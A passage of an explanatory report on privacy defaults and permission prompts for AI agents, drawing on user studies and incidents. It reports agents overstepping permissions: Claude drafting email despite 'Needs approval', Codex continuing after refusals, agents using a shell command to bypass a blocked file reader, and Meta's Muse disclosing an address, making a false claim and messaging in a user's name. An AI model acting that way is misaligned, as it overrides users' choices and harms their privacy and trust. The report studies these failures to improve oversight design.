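King and colleagues found that the companies typically excluded business customers' data from training unless the customer opted in. Two also had more protective defaults for teenagers. Google trained on conversations of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in, and Microsoft did not train on conversations of signed-in users under 18. These companies can therefore set protective defaults, at least for some of their data. An agent that a developer builds on a business account may also start from a different default than the same company's consumer chatbot.

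OpenAI labeled its setting "Improve the model for everyone." King and colleagues argue that this wording plays on guilt and that such appeals omit the risks to users. The label also makes the default look more like a recommendation, because turning the setting off means rejecting what looks like a contribution to the public good.

### When companies reverse a default

Public protest can change a default. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves images of the screen so that users can search for things they have seen. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default on a new line of computers. Security researchers objected that the stored images could expose passwords and private messages, and in June the company said Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Recall stores the images on the user's own computer, so this default was about collecting data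 rather than disclosing them to Microsoft.

Similarly, according to King and colleagues, OpenAI made conversations that users shared through a link available to search engines, then withdrew the feature after a public backlash. Someone who sends a link to a friend does not necessarily agree, by doing so, to let strangers find the conversation through a search.

Companies also switch from opt-in to opt-out. Before its 2025 change, Anthropic trained on consumer conversations only if the user had explicitly opted in. A user who left the setting alone would have kept their conversations out of training under the old default and contributed them under the new one, so inaction cannot be read as the user's choice in both cases.

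### Why few opt-outs do not show agreement

Suppose 4 percent of a company's users turn off training on their conversations. The company knows that these users objected, noticed the setting and managed to change it. The other 96 percent may include people who agree, people who don't care and people who never learned that the setting exists.

Testing the opposite default on a similar group of people helps to separate deliberate choices from passive acceptance of the default. In a simple model, some people always agree, some always refuse, and passive users keep whatever is preset. Only those who always agree take part under opt-in, while passive users also take part under opt-out, so the difference between the two participation rates gives the share of passive users.

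For the positive wording in the second experiment by Johnson and colleagues, the calculation is as follows:

- 59.9 percent took part under opt-in, so they always agree.
- 10.8 percent stayed out under opt-out, so they always refuse.
- The remaining 29.3 percent are passive.

The model assumes that the groups are comparable and that nobody reacts against a default by doing the opposite. The two negative results that Jachimowicz and colleagues found suggest that the second assumption sometimes fails.

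A forced choice shows what passive users say when they have to answer. In this experiment 88.5 percent agreed, which implies that nearly all the passive users were willing to be contacted. The opt-out default happened to match what people said they wanted, but Johnson and colleagues could not have learned this by counting opt-outs. For cookies, almost everyone refused when the boxes started empty, which suggests that many passive users would not actively agree. However, visitors to the German site could ignore the notice, so they did not face a forced choice.

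Forced choice has weaknesses too. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, the negative wording lowered agreement from 88.5 to 70.8 percent even with nothing preselected. People may also misunderstand what declining does. When Utz and colleagues asked 94 people what would happen if they declined cookies, 28 expected to lose access to the website. Someone who accepts for that reason has not necessarily agreed to tracking. For a forced choice to be fair, the interface has to explain what happens after each answer, and the rest of the service must still work after a "no". Forced choice also interrupts the user, so it suits lasting settings better than every field of a booking form.

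Apple's tracking prompt comes close to a forced choice. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask before tracking a person across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt has a button to allow tracking and one to refuse it, and apps are forbidden to track without permission.

The acceptance rate for this prompt depends on which users are counted. Suppose 100 people install an app, 20 of them have turned off all tracking requests in the phone's settings, and 32 of the other 80 tap "allow." The rate is then 40 percent among users who saw the prompt but 32 percent among all users. An app that shows the prompt only to its most loyal users could have an even higher rate. A reported rate is hard to interpret unless readers know who was counted.

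A company can test whether its users agree by randomly giving new users an opt-in, an opt-out or a forced choice, with the same wording each time, and counting everyone who reached the screen. It should record what data each design would have released without collecting that data, to avoid taking it from people who merely overlooked the setting. This matters especially in the EU, where silence does not count as consent.

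### Defaults fitted to the individual

Any single default will be wrong for some people, and many of them will never change it. Researchers have built models that predict people's privacy decisions, and these could be used to choose default settings for each user instead. For example, a traveler who has always refused to let hotels keep a phone number would start with that setting off.

Defaults fitted to each person could leave fewer people with settings they dislike. The predictor that Wu and colleagues tested matched more of people's choices than a default of sharing everything would have. But it would also have shared some data that people had refused to share, which a default of withholding everything never does. Fitted defaults are therefore most attractive for low-stakes data such as a seat preference. For passport numbers, withholding is the safer default for everyone.

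An important objection to fitting defaults to each user is that it hides the company's choice. When a company sets one default for everybody, a journalist can report it, users can compare it with what they want, and a regulator can check it with a single test account. The protest against Microsoft's Recall was possible because the planned setting was public and the same for all buyers. If each user starts with different settings, a harmful one may look like that person's own preference, and nobody else may see it.

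Fitting the default to each user also makes acceptance harder to interpret. Users adopted most of the recommendations from Liu and colleagues' permission assistant, but some may have done so because the software recommended them. A setting that is already in place and supposedly matches the user's wishes could influence them even more. If the company counts every unchanged setting as a correct prediction, it will overestimate its predictor's accuracy.

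The company's interests may differ from the user's as well. Software that predicts which settings a traveler wants could also predict which travelers never change their settings. A company that profits from data could then turn sharing on by default for those travelers and give protective settings to the ones most likely to complain.

Several measures would reduce these risks. The agent can show all the fitted settings on one screen during setup and explain the basis for each. It can use its predictions to tighten settings automatically, but require the traveler to act before it loosens any. The company can also require a small random group of users to choose their own settings, then compare their choices with the predicted ones. If 40 percent of that group choose something other than the prediction, but only 5 percent of other users ever change their settings, the fitted defaults are probably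 keeping many people on settings they would not have picked.

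## Asking for confirmation: what users do with the prompt

The flight agent reaches a field that it isn't allowed to fill in alone, so it shows the traveler a box that reads "Submit form?" with the buttons "Allow" and "Deny." The traveler taps "Allow," and the agent sends the passport number. This counts as a semi-automated decision because the agent needed the tap to proceed, but the traveler may not have made a real decision. The evidence on how people answer such prompts is discouraging.

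### When a click counts as a decision

Users make a real decision at a confirmation prompt only if they notice it, understand what the agent will share and with whom, and can refuse without having to abandon the task. Over many prompts, a user who is really deciding should also refuse occasionally.

The box above doesn't make clear what the traveler is approving, because "Submit form?" leaves out both the passport number and the recipient. It may also make refusing difficult. If "Deny" ends the booking, a traveler who has spent twenty minutes finding a fare will probably approve almost any request. A fairer prompt would let the traveler skip the field, enter the number by hand, or have the agent try another seller.

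A refusal also has to remain in force when the agent tries another approach. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. The researchers suggest letting users reject either a single action or a whole approach. If the traveler says "do not read my passport number from memory," the agent can still look for it in an old email. The traveler could prevent this by saying "nobody gets my passport number for this trip."

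It is hard to tell from an approval rate whether people refuse often enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a 93 percent approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Suppose that 5 out of 100 requests are bad. A user who approves 93 may have refused all five bad ones and two harmless ones, or seven harmless ones and none of the bad ones. A tester can distinguish these cases only by knowing which requests were bad, for example by planting a few, such as a florist's request for a passport number.

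### Approving what one would not have written

Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested how well people catch an agent's privacy mistakes. They assigned 300 people in the United States to six situations, 50 to each. Some replied to their mother's question about work, for example, while others played a therapist posting on Facebook about treatment.

1. Participants read invented background material, such as messages and notes, and wrote their own message.
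2. They then read a message that an AI agent had written for the same situation, and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's, or thought both looked good.
3. Only then did the researchers point out the sensitive items in the agent's message, naming the kind of information, the recipient and the people it could affect. Participants rated how harmful it would be to disclose each item.

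In their own messages, participants disclosed on average 15.7 percent of the items they later rated as harmful. But 48.0 percent of them preferred the agent's message or thought both looked good. Harmful disclosure rises to 38.4 percent if only a clear preference for the agent's message counts as approval, and to 55.0 percent if "both look good" counts too. The higher figure is probably closer to real use, where people seldom have their own draft to compare, and they tap "send" if nothing looks wrong.

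The researchers sorted participants by what they chose and why. Four people fit none of the groups.

| What participants did | Share |
|---|---|
| Kept their own message and gave privacy as a reason | 28.3% |
| Kept their own message for other reasons, and saw harm only when the researchers pointed it out | 12.7% |
| Kept their own message for other reasons, and saw no harm even then | 7.3% |
| Accepted the agent's message, and saw harm only when the researchers pointed it out | 21.3% |
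| Accepted the agent's message, and saw no harm even then | 19.3% |
| Had already disclosed the same harmful items in their own message | 9.7% |

Only the people in the first row oversaw the agent effectively. Those in the next two rows also rejected the leaks, but by luck, since many of them just preferred their own voice. The most worrying group accepted the agent's message and later saw harm in it. Their own drafts had disclosed only 9.6 percent of the items they considered harmful, while the messages they accepted disclosed all of these items. More than half of this group praised the agent's message for its detail, though the extra detail can be the very information that should have stayed private.

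The agents ran on models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early Claude Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues chose cases in which the agent had leaked every sensitive item, so the 55.0 percent figure does not estimate how often agents leak. Measuring that requires a different kind of test. For example, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026) jointly checked for leaks while agents carried out 12 routine tasks.

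Newer models may leak less often, but this does not make people better at catching the remaining leaks and could make them worse at it. A user who has approved a hundred messages without leaks has less reason to check the next one carefully. Some of the participants who rejected the agent's message only because of its tone would also approve it if the model wrote more naturally.

The survey did not mention privacy until participants had chosen. This is more realistic for a prompt such as "Send this reply?", where the user approves finished work, than for "Share your passport number with this airline?", where the data is specified. People might well have caught more leaks if the sensitive items had been listed in a prompt. After the researchers pointed out these items, the share of participants who raised privacy concerns about delegating to an agent rose from 15.3 to 36.7 percent. Drawing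 attention to harm may also have raised the harm ratings, but the same ratings apply to both messages, so any increase cannot explain the gap between the messages.

The prompts in Yan's simulated day of agent actions come closer to naming the data. Each request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny all 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. They approved 94.1 percent of the necessary actions and 40.3 percent of the excessive ones, so they distinguished between the two. Even so, 12 of the 34 let the agent read private messages that the task did not require.

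Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travelers would welcome. Stronger evidence of poor decisions comes from the group that set standing rules. Before the simulated day began, some of its members said the agent should never take certain actions. The agent later asked them about one of these actions in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24. Participants in all the groups still reported feeling highly in control, so asking users how in control they feel is a poor way to test a prompt.

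### Habituation and automation bias

People can approve a bad request because they no longer look at prompts (habituation) or because they accept the machine's proposal without checking it against other information (automation bias). Automation bias can occur the first time a person sees a prompt.

Automation bias explains the results of Zhang and colleagues better than habituation to a prompt does, especially since the people who accepted leaks they later considered harmful had started out with high trust in the agent. Habituation cannot explain the results, because each participant judged only one message, after writing one themselves. Automation bias may not be the whole explanation, because some participants may have been thinking about how helpful the message was rather than privacy.

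Some people who use agents at work report habituation to permission requests. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6 percent of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions said they had become less careful about requests over time. The researchers suspect the true share is higher because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Just under half of the survey respondents said they read requests carefully, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. Still, 63.6 percent said they look more closely when a request is unexpected.

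A tester can separate the two failures by planting the same bad request in several versions of a product.

| Result | Likely failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Users catch the request on the first day but miss it after a month | Habituation | Ask less often, and make the rare serious prompt look different |
| Users catch it when the agent recommends nothing but miss it when the agent recommends "allow" | Automation bias | Remove the recommendation, or show facts that users can check it against |
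| Users miss it in every version | They do not understand the request | Name the data, the recipient and the purpose |

The remedies can work against each other. Adding facts to counter automation bias makes a prompt longer, and people who face many long prompts stop reading them. In the practitioner survey, 42.1 percent said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. But asking less often may make users think the agent has everything under control.

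Another possible remedy for automation bias is to have people think for themselves before they see the machine's proposal. Zhang and colleagues in effect tried this by having participants write their own message first. The researchers suspect this made participants more attentive than they would be in everyday use. Nearly half still accepted the agent's message, so this remedy is unlikely to be enough by itself.

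### What commercial agents did in mid-2026

Michael and Roesner found that companies gave users few ways to avoid either failure. Four of the five agents they tried in May and June 2026 relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. These were the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode and Codex. The usual alternative was automatic review by a language model.

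Codex's automatic review was off by default, and users could turn it on or off at any time. But the setting covered every tool in a session, so users could not leave file edits to the reviewer and still approve each outgoing email themselves.

The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow," "Needs approval" and "Blocked." The researchers chose "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log recorded that the action required no approval. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. The researchers reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

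An unsent draft does little harm, and the researchers had asked for one. But a user who selects "Needs approval" expects a prompt every time, and no setting guaranteed that. Even with "Needs approval" selected, the product sometimes created the draft fully automatically. The setting might behave differently for a more sensitive action, but a user can't know without trying it.

Claude Cowork's permissions lasted longer than users might expect. Once a session had permission to delete files in a folder, the user could not withdraw it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the app's history and kept the permission when the user reopened it.

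The researchers were still consulting sources in October 2026 for a later version of the article, which mentions no fix for the approval setting. That is weak evidence about the current product, because companies can change such behavior without announcing it. Anyone who relies on the setting can test it in a few minutes by selecting "Needs approval," asking for a harmless draft and watching for a prompt. Claude skipped the prompt only some of the time, so they would need to repeat the test several times, and do so again after each update.

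### Asking less often

Too many prompts can lead users to switch them off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing access to people's files and identified the user's review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, because people rarely post one when nothing goes wrong.

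However, fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better answers. In another of Yan's groups, a language model first screened the 18 actions. It allowed eight necessary ones and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven excessive actions, which users had not requested. Users approved 46.1 percent of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3 percent in the group that had to judge all 18 actions. The session took about 11 minutes, which is too short for much habituation to develop, so fewer prompts might still help over months.

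Which prompts a system removes matters as much as how many it removes. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can edit and delete files without asking, and the user reviews the result at the end. YoloFS interrupts the user mainly when the agent tries to open something sensitive, because nobody can undo a disclosure. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99 percent of the time, as often as they did without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user.

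The flight agent can likewise fill in the whole booking form without asking and show the traveler one summary before submitting it, as long as the website does not transmit each field while the agent types. This replaces a dozen prompts with one. But the traveler can easily overlook the passport number when a single "Allow" button covers twelve items, so the summary should list sensitive items separately and let the traveler remove any of them.

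### Offering a scope instead of yes or no

Many agents offer "Allow once" and "Always allow." The first leads to more prompts, and the second often grants far more than the user intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs permission to email a financial report. A user who chooses "Always allow" for the email tool also authorizes every future email, to any recipient and with any attachment.

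Their system, ConLeash, instead asks how far the permission should extend. It works with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and checks each action before the tool receives it.

1. A language model describes the action by where the data come from, where they would go, how sensitive they are and what the action would do.
2. Ordinary code compares this description with the limits the user has already approved. If the action falls within them, it goes ahead without a prompt.
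3. If the action goes beyond them, ConLeash asks the user and offers several scopes. The user's choice becomes a new limit.
4. If the action breaks a firm rule that the user has written, such as never sending a tax form to others, ConLeash blocks it.

For a passport number, the choices could be to share it with this airline for this booking, with this airline for any booking, or with any airline. A traveler who picks the second would see no prompt on the next trip with that airline, but would see one if a hotel asked for the number.

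Li and colleagues had 16 people complete tasks with ConLeash and with ordinary prompts. Participants chose a form of "Always allow" in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent of those with ordinary prompts. ConLeash also let 41.9 percent of the agent's actions proceed because the user had already approved their scope. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

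The increase in "Always allow" is an improvement only if the scopes were right, which click counts cannot establish. A group of 16, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, is also too small to show how most people would choose. But the participants' existing habits are a good reason to prefer scopes. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. If people are going to click "Always allow" anyway, a narrow scope limits the damage. This protection is lost if the broadest scope is the most prominent button, so the prompt should present the narrowest one first and leave out scopes that nobody should grant by habit.

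In 50 recorded work sessions from six developers, ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, while Claude Code's automatic review caught about 2 percent of them. Li and colleagues used ConLeash's own definition to decide which actions went beyond authorization, so the comparison favors their tool. They also point out that the automatic review was designed to catch inherently dangerous actions, not unauthorized ones. In one session, an agent that had been working in one project's folder deleted a folder in another. The automatic review classified this as a routine file operation, but ConLeash flagged it because the user had approved only the first project.

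### Showing the data and the recipient

Agents often ask users to approve a technical command. Among the reports that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, 31 involved prompts that did not give users enough information to decide. Some prompts showed long scripts that few people could interpret, while others were short but no clearer. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

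A useful privacy prompt tells the user what approving it will do. An agent booking a flight might ask, "Send your passport number to this booking service? This flight is domestic, and the airline does not require it." Without the second sentence, the traveler may assume the booking requires the number.

The agent needs a reliable source for such a description, and the booking service's own explanation is not reliable. Using a language model to translate technical requests into plain language is also risky. Yan built a program that sorts tools into categories, such as spending money or deleting files, based on the developers' descriptions. When Yan simulated a rule against each category, the program failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked. It also labeled some of the more ambiguous tools differently between runs.

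The facts in the prompt should therefore come from the outgoing request wherever possible. Ordinary code can read the web address that will receive the data and check whether the request contains the stored passport number. A language model can add an explanation, but the prompt should keep it visibly separate from these facts.

Refusals should likewise apply to the data rather than the command. In several reports Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent that could not open a file with its built-in reader opened it with a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system. If the traveler's "no" blocks only one tool, the agent may send the passport number with another. YoloFS avoids this by attaching each rule to the file's location, so the rule applies whichever command the agent uses.

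### Extra friction for what cannot be undone

If users' attention is scarce, designers should reserve it for disclosures that nobody can reverse. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends a stronger warning or an additional confirmation when the user cannot undo an action.

People's instincts about risk may not help much with privacy decisions. Of the practitioners surveyed, 98.1 percent were more willing to grant an agent read-only access. This makes sense for protecting files, since reading does not change them, but reading is often the step that irreversibly exposes private information. An agent that runs on a company's servers sends them whatever it reads, and it may later include the information in a message to someone else. A prompt that labels such access "read-only" could make users less careful just when the disclosure happens.

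In *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a browser add-on of the same name that varies how it interrupts users with the sensitivity of the data. The add-on uses a language model on the user's device to find personal information on a web page before the agent sees it. It hides less sensitive items by default and lists them in a side panel, where the user can release them without stopping the task. For highly sensitive items, it pauses the agent until the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny."

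Fourteen people compared PrivWeb with a version that only notified them and a version that did neither. They perceived less privacy risk with PrivWeb and did not report more mental effort. This supports the idea that people will tolerate a few well-placed interruptions, but perceived risk can differ from actual risk, as the confident participants in Yan's study illustrate. The detector was 75.4 percent accurate on average, and users may never see a prompt for a sensitive item it misses.

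Friction can also be a small task. Before the agent sends a passport number to a new recipient, the traveler might have to pick the recipient from a short list instead of tapping "Allow." Someone who has not read the request will probably pick wrongly or stop to read it. Travelers would not tolerate this task for sharing a seat preference, and if the agent required it for every disclosure, they would soon do it without thinking. It therefore suits only the few disclosures that are both sensitive and irreversible.

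### Comparing whole designs

Most of these studies test one remedy at a time, but a product has to combine several. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a test bed for comparing complete permission designs. They tested six permission assistants in three scenarios. One of the assistants turns a single answer into a broader rule.

No assistant did best in every setting. User input could significantly strengthen privacy and security, and AI support for the user's decisions could reduce mental effort. Brigham and colleagues also conclude that designers have to account for permission fatigue.

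These tests used three simulated responders in place of real users. The comparison can therefore show what each design would do with a given pattern of answers, but not how people would respond to the design. A designer could use such a test bed to rule out weak combinations with little effort, including any that work only if the user reads every prompt. The remaining designs need a trial with real people, long enough for habituation to set in, with planted requests that participants should refuse.

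## Acting first and letting users object

If people approve disclosures they would reject on reflection, a designer may want to drop the confirmation prompt. The flight agent could send the passport number, book the fare and report afterwards, and the traveler would step in only if something looked wrong. This is full automation, because the agent acts without waiting for the traveler's approval. How much control the traveler keeps depends on when they find out and what they can still change by objecting.

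### What the user must do, and by when

| Design | What the user must do to change the outcome | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Veto window | See the notice and object | Before the deadline, while the agent still holds the data |
| Undo function | Notice the mistake and press "undo" | While the system can still restore the earlier state |
| Notification afterwards | Read it, then reverse the action or contact the recipient | Before the recipient uses the data, which may be at once |
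| Log | Think of opening it, find the entry, then act as above | No deadline, so often too late |
| Periodic review | Go through the permissions and rules that have piled up | Before the next disclosure, since earlier ones stand |

Gmail's "Undo Send" is a short veto window, despite its name. Gmail holds the message for up to 30 seconds, then sends it unless the user has cancelled. It doesn't recall an email that has already been sent. An "undo" button for an AI agent's disclosures is likewise useful only if the agent waits before disclosing.

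Products often combine several of these designs. According to Techlicious, Meta promises to notify users before its agent Muse does anything sensitive and to give them a full audit trail of its actions. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes the notification as a requirement for approval, which is stronger. Lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorized them, and users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Meta's executives said Muse doesn't ask about every small action partly because users might become habituated to the requests.

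### What an objection can still change

If the traveler withdraws the agent's access to the passport number, the booking service still has the copy it received. The GDPR may allow the traveler to demand that the service erase it, but the traveler has to rely on the service to comply.

An objection can come too late even when an agent only reads data. In *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Ebrahim Bagheri explains that an agent with access to a credit card account can read the whole transaction history within seconds. A user who changes their mind a minute later protects only future transactions. Similarly, users of OpenAI's "dots," a line of always-on agents, can turn off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT, but this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received. They can ask OpenAI to delete personal information,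 although their rights depend on where they live.

Some of the people affected never get a chance to object, because the notification goes to the user and not to them. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading someone's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, even if they never agreed to that.

Mistakes also differ in how easily the user notices them. In the first field study by Liu and colleagues, 7.6 percent of the changes people made to their permissions restored access they had earlier denied. In interviews, they mainly said they did this because the denial had broken an app or might break it. Users often notice a wrongful refusal because an app stops working, but after a wrongful disclosure everything usually keeps working, so they have no reason to check.

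Reviewing actions afterward therefore works best for catching the least harmful mistakes. It suits actions the agent can fully undo if the user objects, such as drafting a message, filling in a form that stays on the device, or tightening a setting. The agent can take these steps while the traveler sleeps and wait until morning to ask about sharing the passport number.

### Veto windows and escrow

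A veto window only helps users who see the notice in time. In the earlier example, which uses invented values, sending the passport number against the traveler's wishes does 50 units of harm and asking first does 1. If there is a 10 percent chance that the traveler would refuse, sending at once has an expected harm of 5. If the traveler would catch 40 percent of unwanted disclosures during a veto window, the expected harm falls to 3. The traveler would have to catch 80 percent for the window to do as well as asking, and more if the interruption from the notice is counted.

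A longer window catches more objections but delays the task. Ten minutes is enough for someone holding their phone but not for someone on a plane. The agent could start the countdown only when the traveler opens the notice, so that it wouldn't release the number for people who never saw it. But it would still release the number if the traveler opened the notice and then put the phone down. If the traveler has to open the notice anyway, the agent might as well wait for a tap to confirm.

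Escrow extends the time to object to data that a system has already collected. Jessica Colnago and colleagues discussed the idea in a 2020 study based on interviews with 17 people about privacy assistants for the internet of things. A camera in a shopping mall, for example, may record visitors before they can agree or refuse. Under escrow, the recording would stay locked until the visitor had had time to object. Morel and Fischer-Hübner classify this proposal as fully automated. Its legal weakness is that silence is not consent under the GDPR.

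Escrow keeps a decision reversible for longer, but somebody has to hold the data in the meantime, and the visitor has to trust that holder not to look at the data, lose it or release it early. Escrow also requires a recipient that can wait. A mall that studies shopping habits can wait a week, but an airline may need the passport number to issue a ticket.

### Whether people look again

The other designs depend on people returning to their settings or logs. Campus Technology's *People are Shocked — Shocked! — When They Learn* (2015) reports on a study of Android users who got a permission manager for a week and, the next week, daily reminders of how often their apps had shared data.

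| | Permission manager only | With daily reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of permissions | 51 | 69 |
| Permissions restricted | 272 | 122 |
| Apps affected | 76 | 47 |

Twenty-two people made the 51 reviews, just over two each, and only one participant never looked. But after a few days they went back to their old habits until the reminders started. They evidently cared about these settings, since they restricted hundreds of permissions once they had the tool, but they did not keep checking on their own. A new tool in a research study probably also gets more attention than a log that has been in a menu for a year. Designers who rely on periodic review should therefore send reminders and expect users to ignore a dashboard without them.

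### Five percent changed: satisfaction or inertia

People may also leave a setting alone because they like it. Liu and colleagues tested this with the permission assistant whose recommendations users mostly adopted. Spice (2016), in *It’s Automatic*, Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the results, reports that 49 people used the assistant and 23 did not. The draft of the study, which had a smaller sample, describes the schedule:

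1. For two days, the app silently counted how often other apps used data.
2. On the third day, the assistant asked its questions and recommended permissions to deny. Participants could accept all the recommendations, switch individual ones back to "allow," or reject them all. The comparison group received only the permission manager.
3. For the next six days, both groups received one reminder a day about apps' use of a type of data, such as location. They could open the permission manager from the reminder, keep their settings or postpone the matter.

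| | Draft | Finished study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 51 | 72 |
| Recommendations adopted | 73.7% | 78.7% |
| Adopted settings that participants later changed | 5.6% | 5.1% |

Norman Sadeh, one of the researchers, takes the low rate of changes as a sign that the assistant profiled people well. The draft offers some support for this. During the six days of reminders, people in the assistant's group denied another 36 permissions, so at least some of them were changing other settings while leaving the recommended ones alone.

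According to the draft's figures, participants reversed about seven of the 123 recommendations they had accepted (6 percent) and about 11 of the 121 permission denials they had made on their own initiative (9 percent). In this rough comparison, the accepted recommendations were at least as stable as people's own choices, but the numbers are too small to show that they were more stable.

Inertia may explain why people left the denials in place. Every recommendation was to deny a permission, and the reminders discouraged people from reversing these denials by telling them how often apps had used their data. Six days is also a short time for people to notice they had lost a feature. Of the seven people who accepted every recommendation, five said they trusted the assistant, which may have made them less inclined to check.

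Comfort does not settle the question, since people can feel comfortable with settings they checked themselves or with settings they assume good software checked. In the draft, the groups did not differ significantly in how comfortable they were with their settings at the end, while Spice reports that the assistant's users were more comfortable in the finished study.

Satisfaction is probably the better explanation for this study, given how many other settings people changed. But the result is little help in judging systems that act first, because these participants had already seen the recommendations and removed the ones they disliked. They turned down 44 of the 167 recommendations in the draft. An assistant that acted first would have applied those 44 as well. If people had later reversed them at the 5.6 percent rate, they would have corrected two or three. They would probably have corrected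 more, since people notice when an app breaks, but we can't tell from the study how many.

A company can distinguish between the two explanations by getting users' agreement to a test, then mixing a few randomly chosen, harmless restrictions in with the predicted ones. If users reverse the random restrictions no more often than the predicted ones, unchanged settings are poor evidence that the predictions were right.

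Moses Namara, Henry Sloan and Bart Knijnenburg compared acting first with recommending in *The Effectiveness of Adaptation Methods in Improving User Engagement and Privacy Protection on Social Network Sites* (2022). In their experiment, 406 people used a prototype social network that adjusted privacy features for them, suggested adjustments, or only highlighted the features. Automatic adjustment protected privacy the most. Suggestions led people to engage most with the features and got the best ratings, as long as the suggestions were not awkward.

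The better design therefore depends on the designer's aim. Automation makes settings stricter even for people who pay no attention, but suggestions are better if the aim is for people to know and choose their settings. Neither result supports automatic sharing, because it would disclose the data of users who pay no attention. Participants also used a prototype, and they might have objected more if they had been using accounts with their own friends and photographs.

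### Automation that only withdraws access

Android acts first in the safer direction by withdrawing sensitive permissions, such as location and camera access, from apps that the user has not opened for a few months. Google introduced this feature in Android 11, released in 2020, and later extended it to phones running versions as old as Android 6. The user can exempt an app, and an app that has lost a permission can ask for it again when the user next opens it.

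When the system acts first, the user has to act only if it was wrong, and usually finds out at a convenient moment. Suppose the system has revoked a travel app's location access. Someone who opens the app before a summer trip sees a location prompt and taps "allow," which corrects the mistake in a few seconds. If they never open the app again, the system has removed access that they had probably forgotten about.

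The rule is based on the assumption that people open the apps they use, which is false for apps that work in the background. A parent may depend on a family safety app for months without opening it. If the phone withdraws the app's location permission, the parent may find out only when they need to know where a child is. Google lets developers of such apps ask the user for an exemption. This is a sensible use of a prompt because wrongly withdrawing permission is unusually harmful in these cases.

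The share of withdrawn permissions that users restore would be a useful measure of the feature, but a low share could mean that the system was right to withdraw the permissions, that people forgot the app, or that they had not yet noticed a problem. People don't restore permissions for apps they have abandoned, so a tester should count restorations only among people who opened the app again.

The flight agent could use the same rule. If the traveler has not booked a trip in three months, the agent loses access to the passport number and asks for it again before the next booking. This would also help with permissions that last longer than they are needed, like the one Claude Cowork kept in old sessions.

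### The home-address case

Matt Robb's keyboard sale shows how little a report after the fact can repair. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, gives the timeline from a screenshot of Muse's report to Robb:

- At about 9:15 p.m. the buyer reached Robb's building and began sending messages.
- At 9:27 Muse replied from Robb's account that he was there, which was false.
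- At 9:38 the buyer left, and gave Robb a negative rating.

Robb learned of this late that night. By then Muse had also sent the buyer an apology in his name, without his involvement.

Meta's first public reply came from David Singleton of the Muse team, who said he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that in similar reports, the company had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb answered that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer had arrived. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) rightly cautioned at the time that the screenshots and Robb's account could not show whether Muse had overstepped a permission.

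According to a later account by Grantham-Philips, Robb learned that the disclosure resulted from "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before giving out the address or accepting an offer. Muse therefore apparently had some permission to disclose the address, although it did not ask him at the time.

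Even so, allowing access to the profile did not mean agreeing to the meeting. Meta did admit a different mistake, in which Muse seemingly suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum for another item.

Robb would have had to object to each of Muse's steps by a different time. He could have canceled the pickup at any time before the buyer arrived if he had known about it, so a notice when Muse agreed to the meeting would have been enough. But only a prompt before Muse sent the address could have kept the address private. Robb's remedies also affected only Muse's future actions. He told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking, and later disconnected it from most of his apps.

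A second dispute about Muse concerns access rather than disclosure. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that the agent had watched notifications on his Mac, including messages, without his permission. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the integration is "entirely opt-in" and requires the user to turn on two separate settings. Aten said he had not granted those permissions.

Both disputes were about what the user had allowed. A log that lists only the agent's actions cannot settle that question. It should also record every grant of permission, with its time, its scope and the wording on the screen when the user agreed. Users should be able to export the log, since otherwise the company under suspicion controls the only evidence.

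### Optional fields that agents fill in

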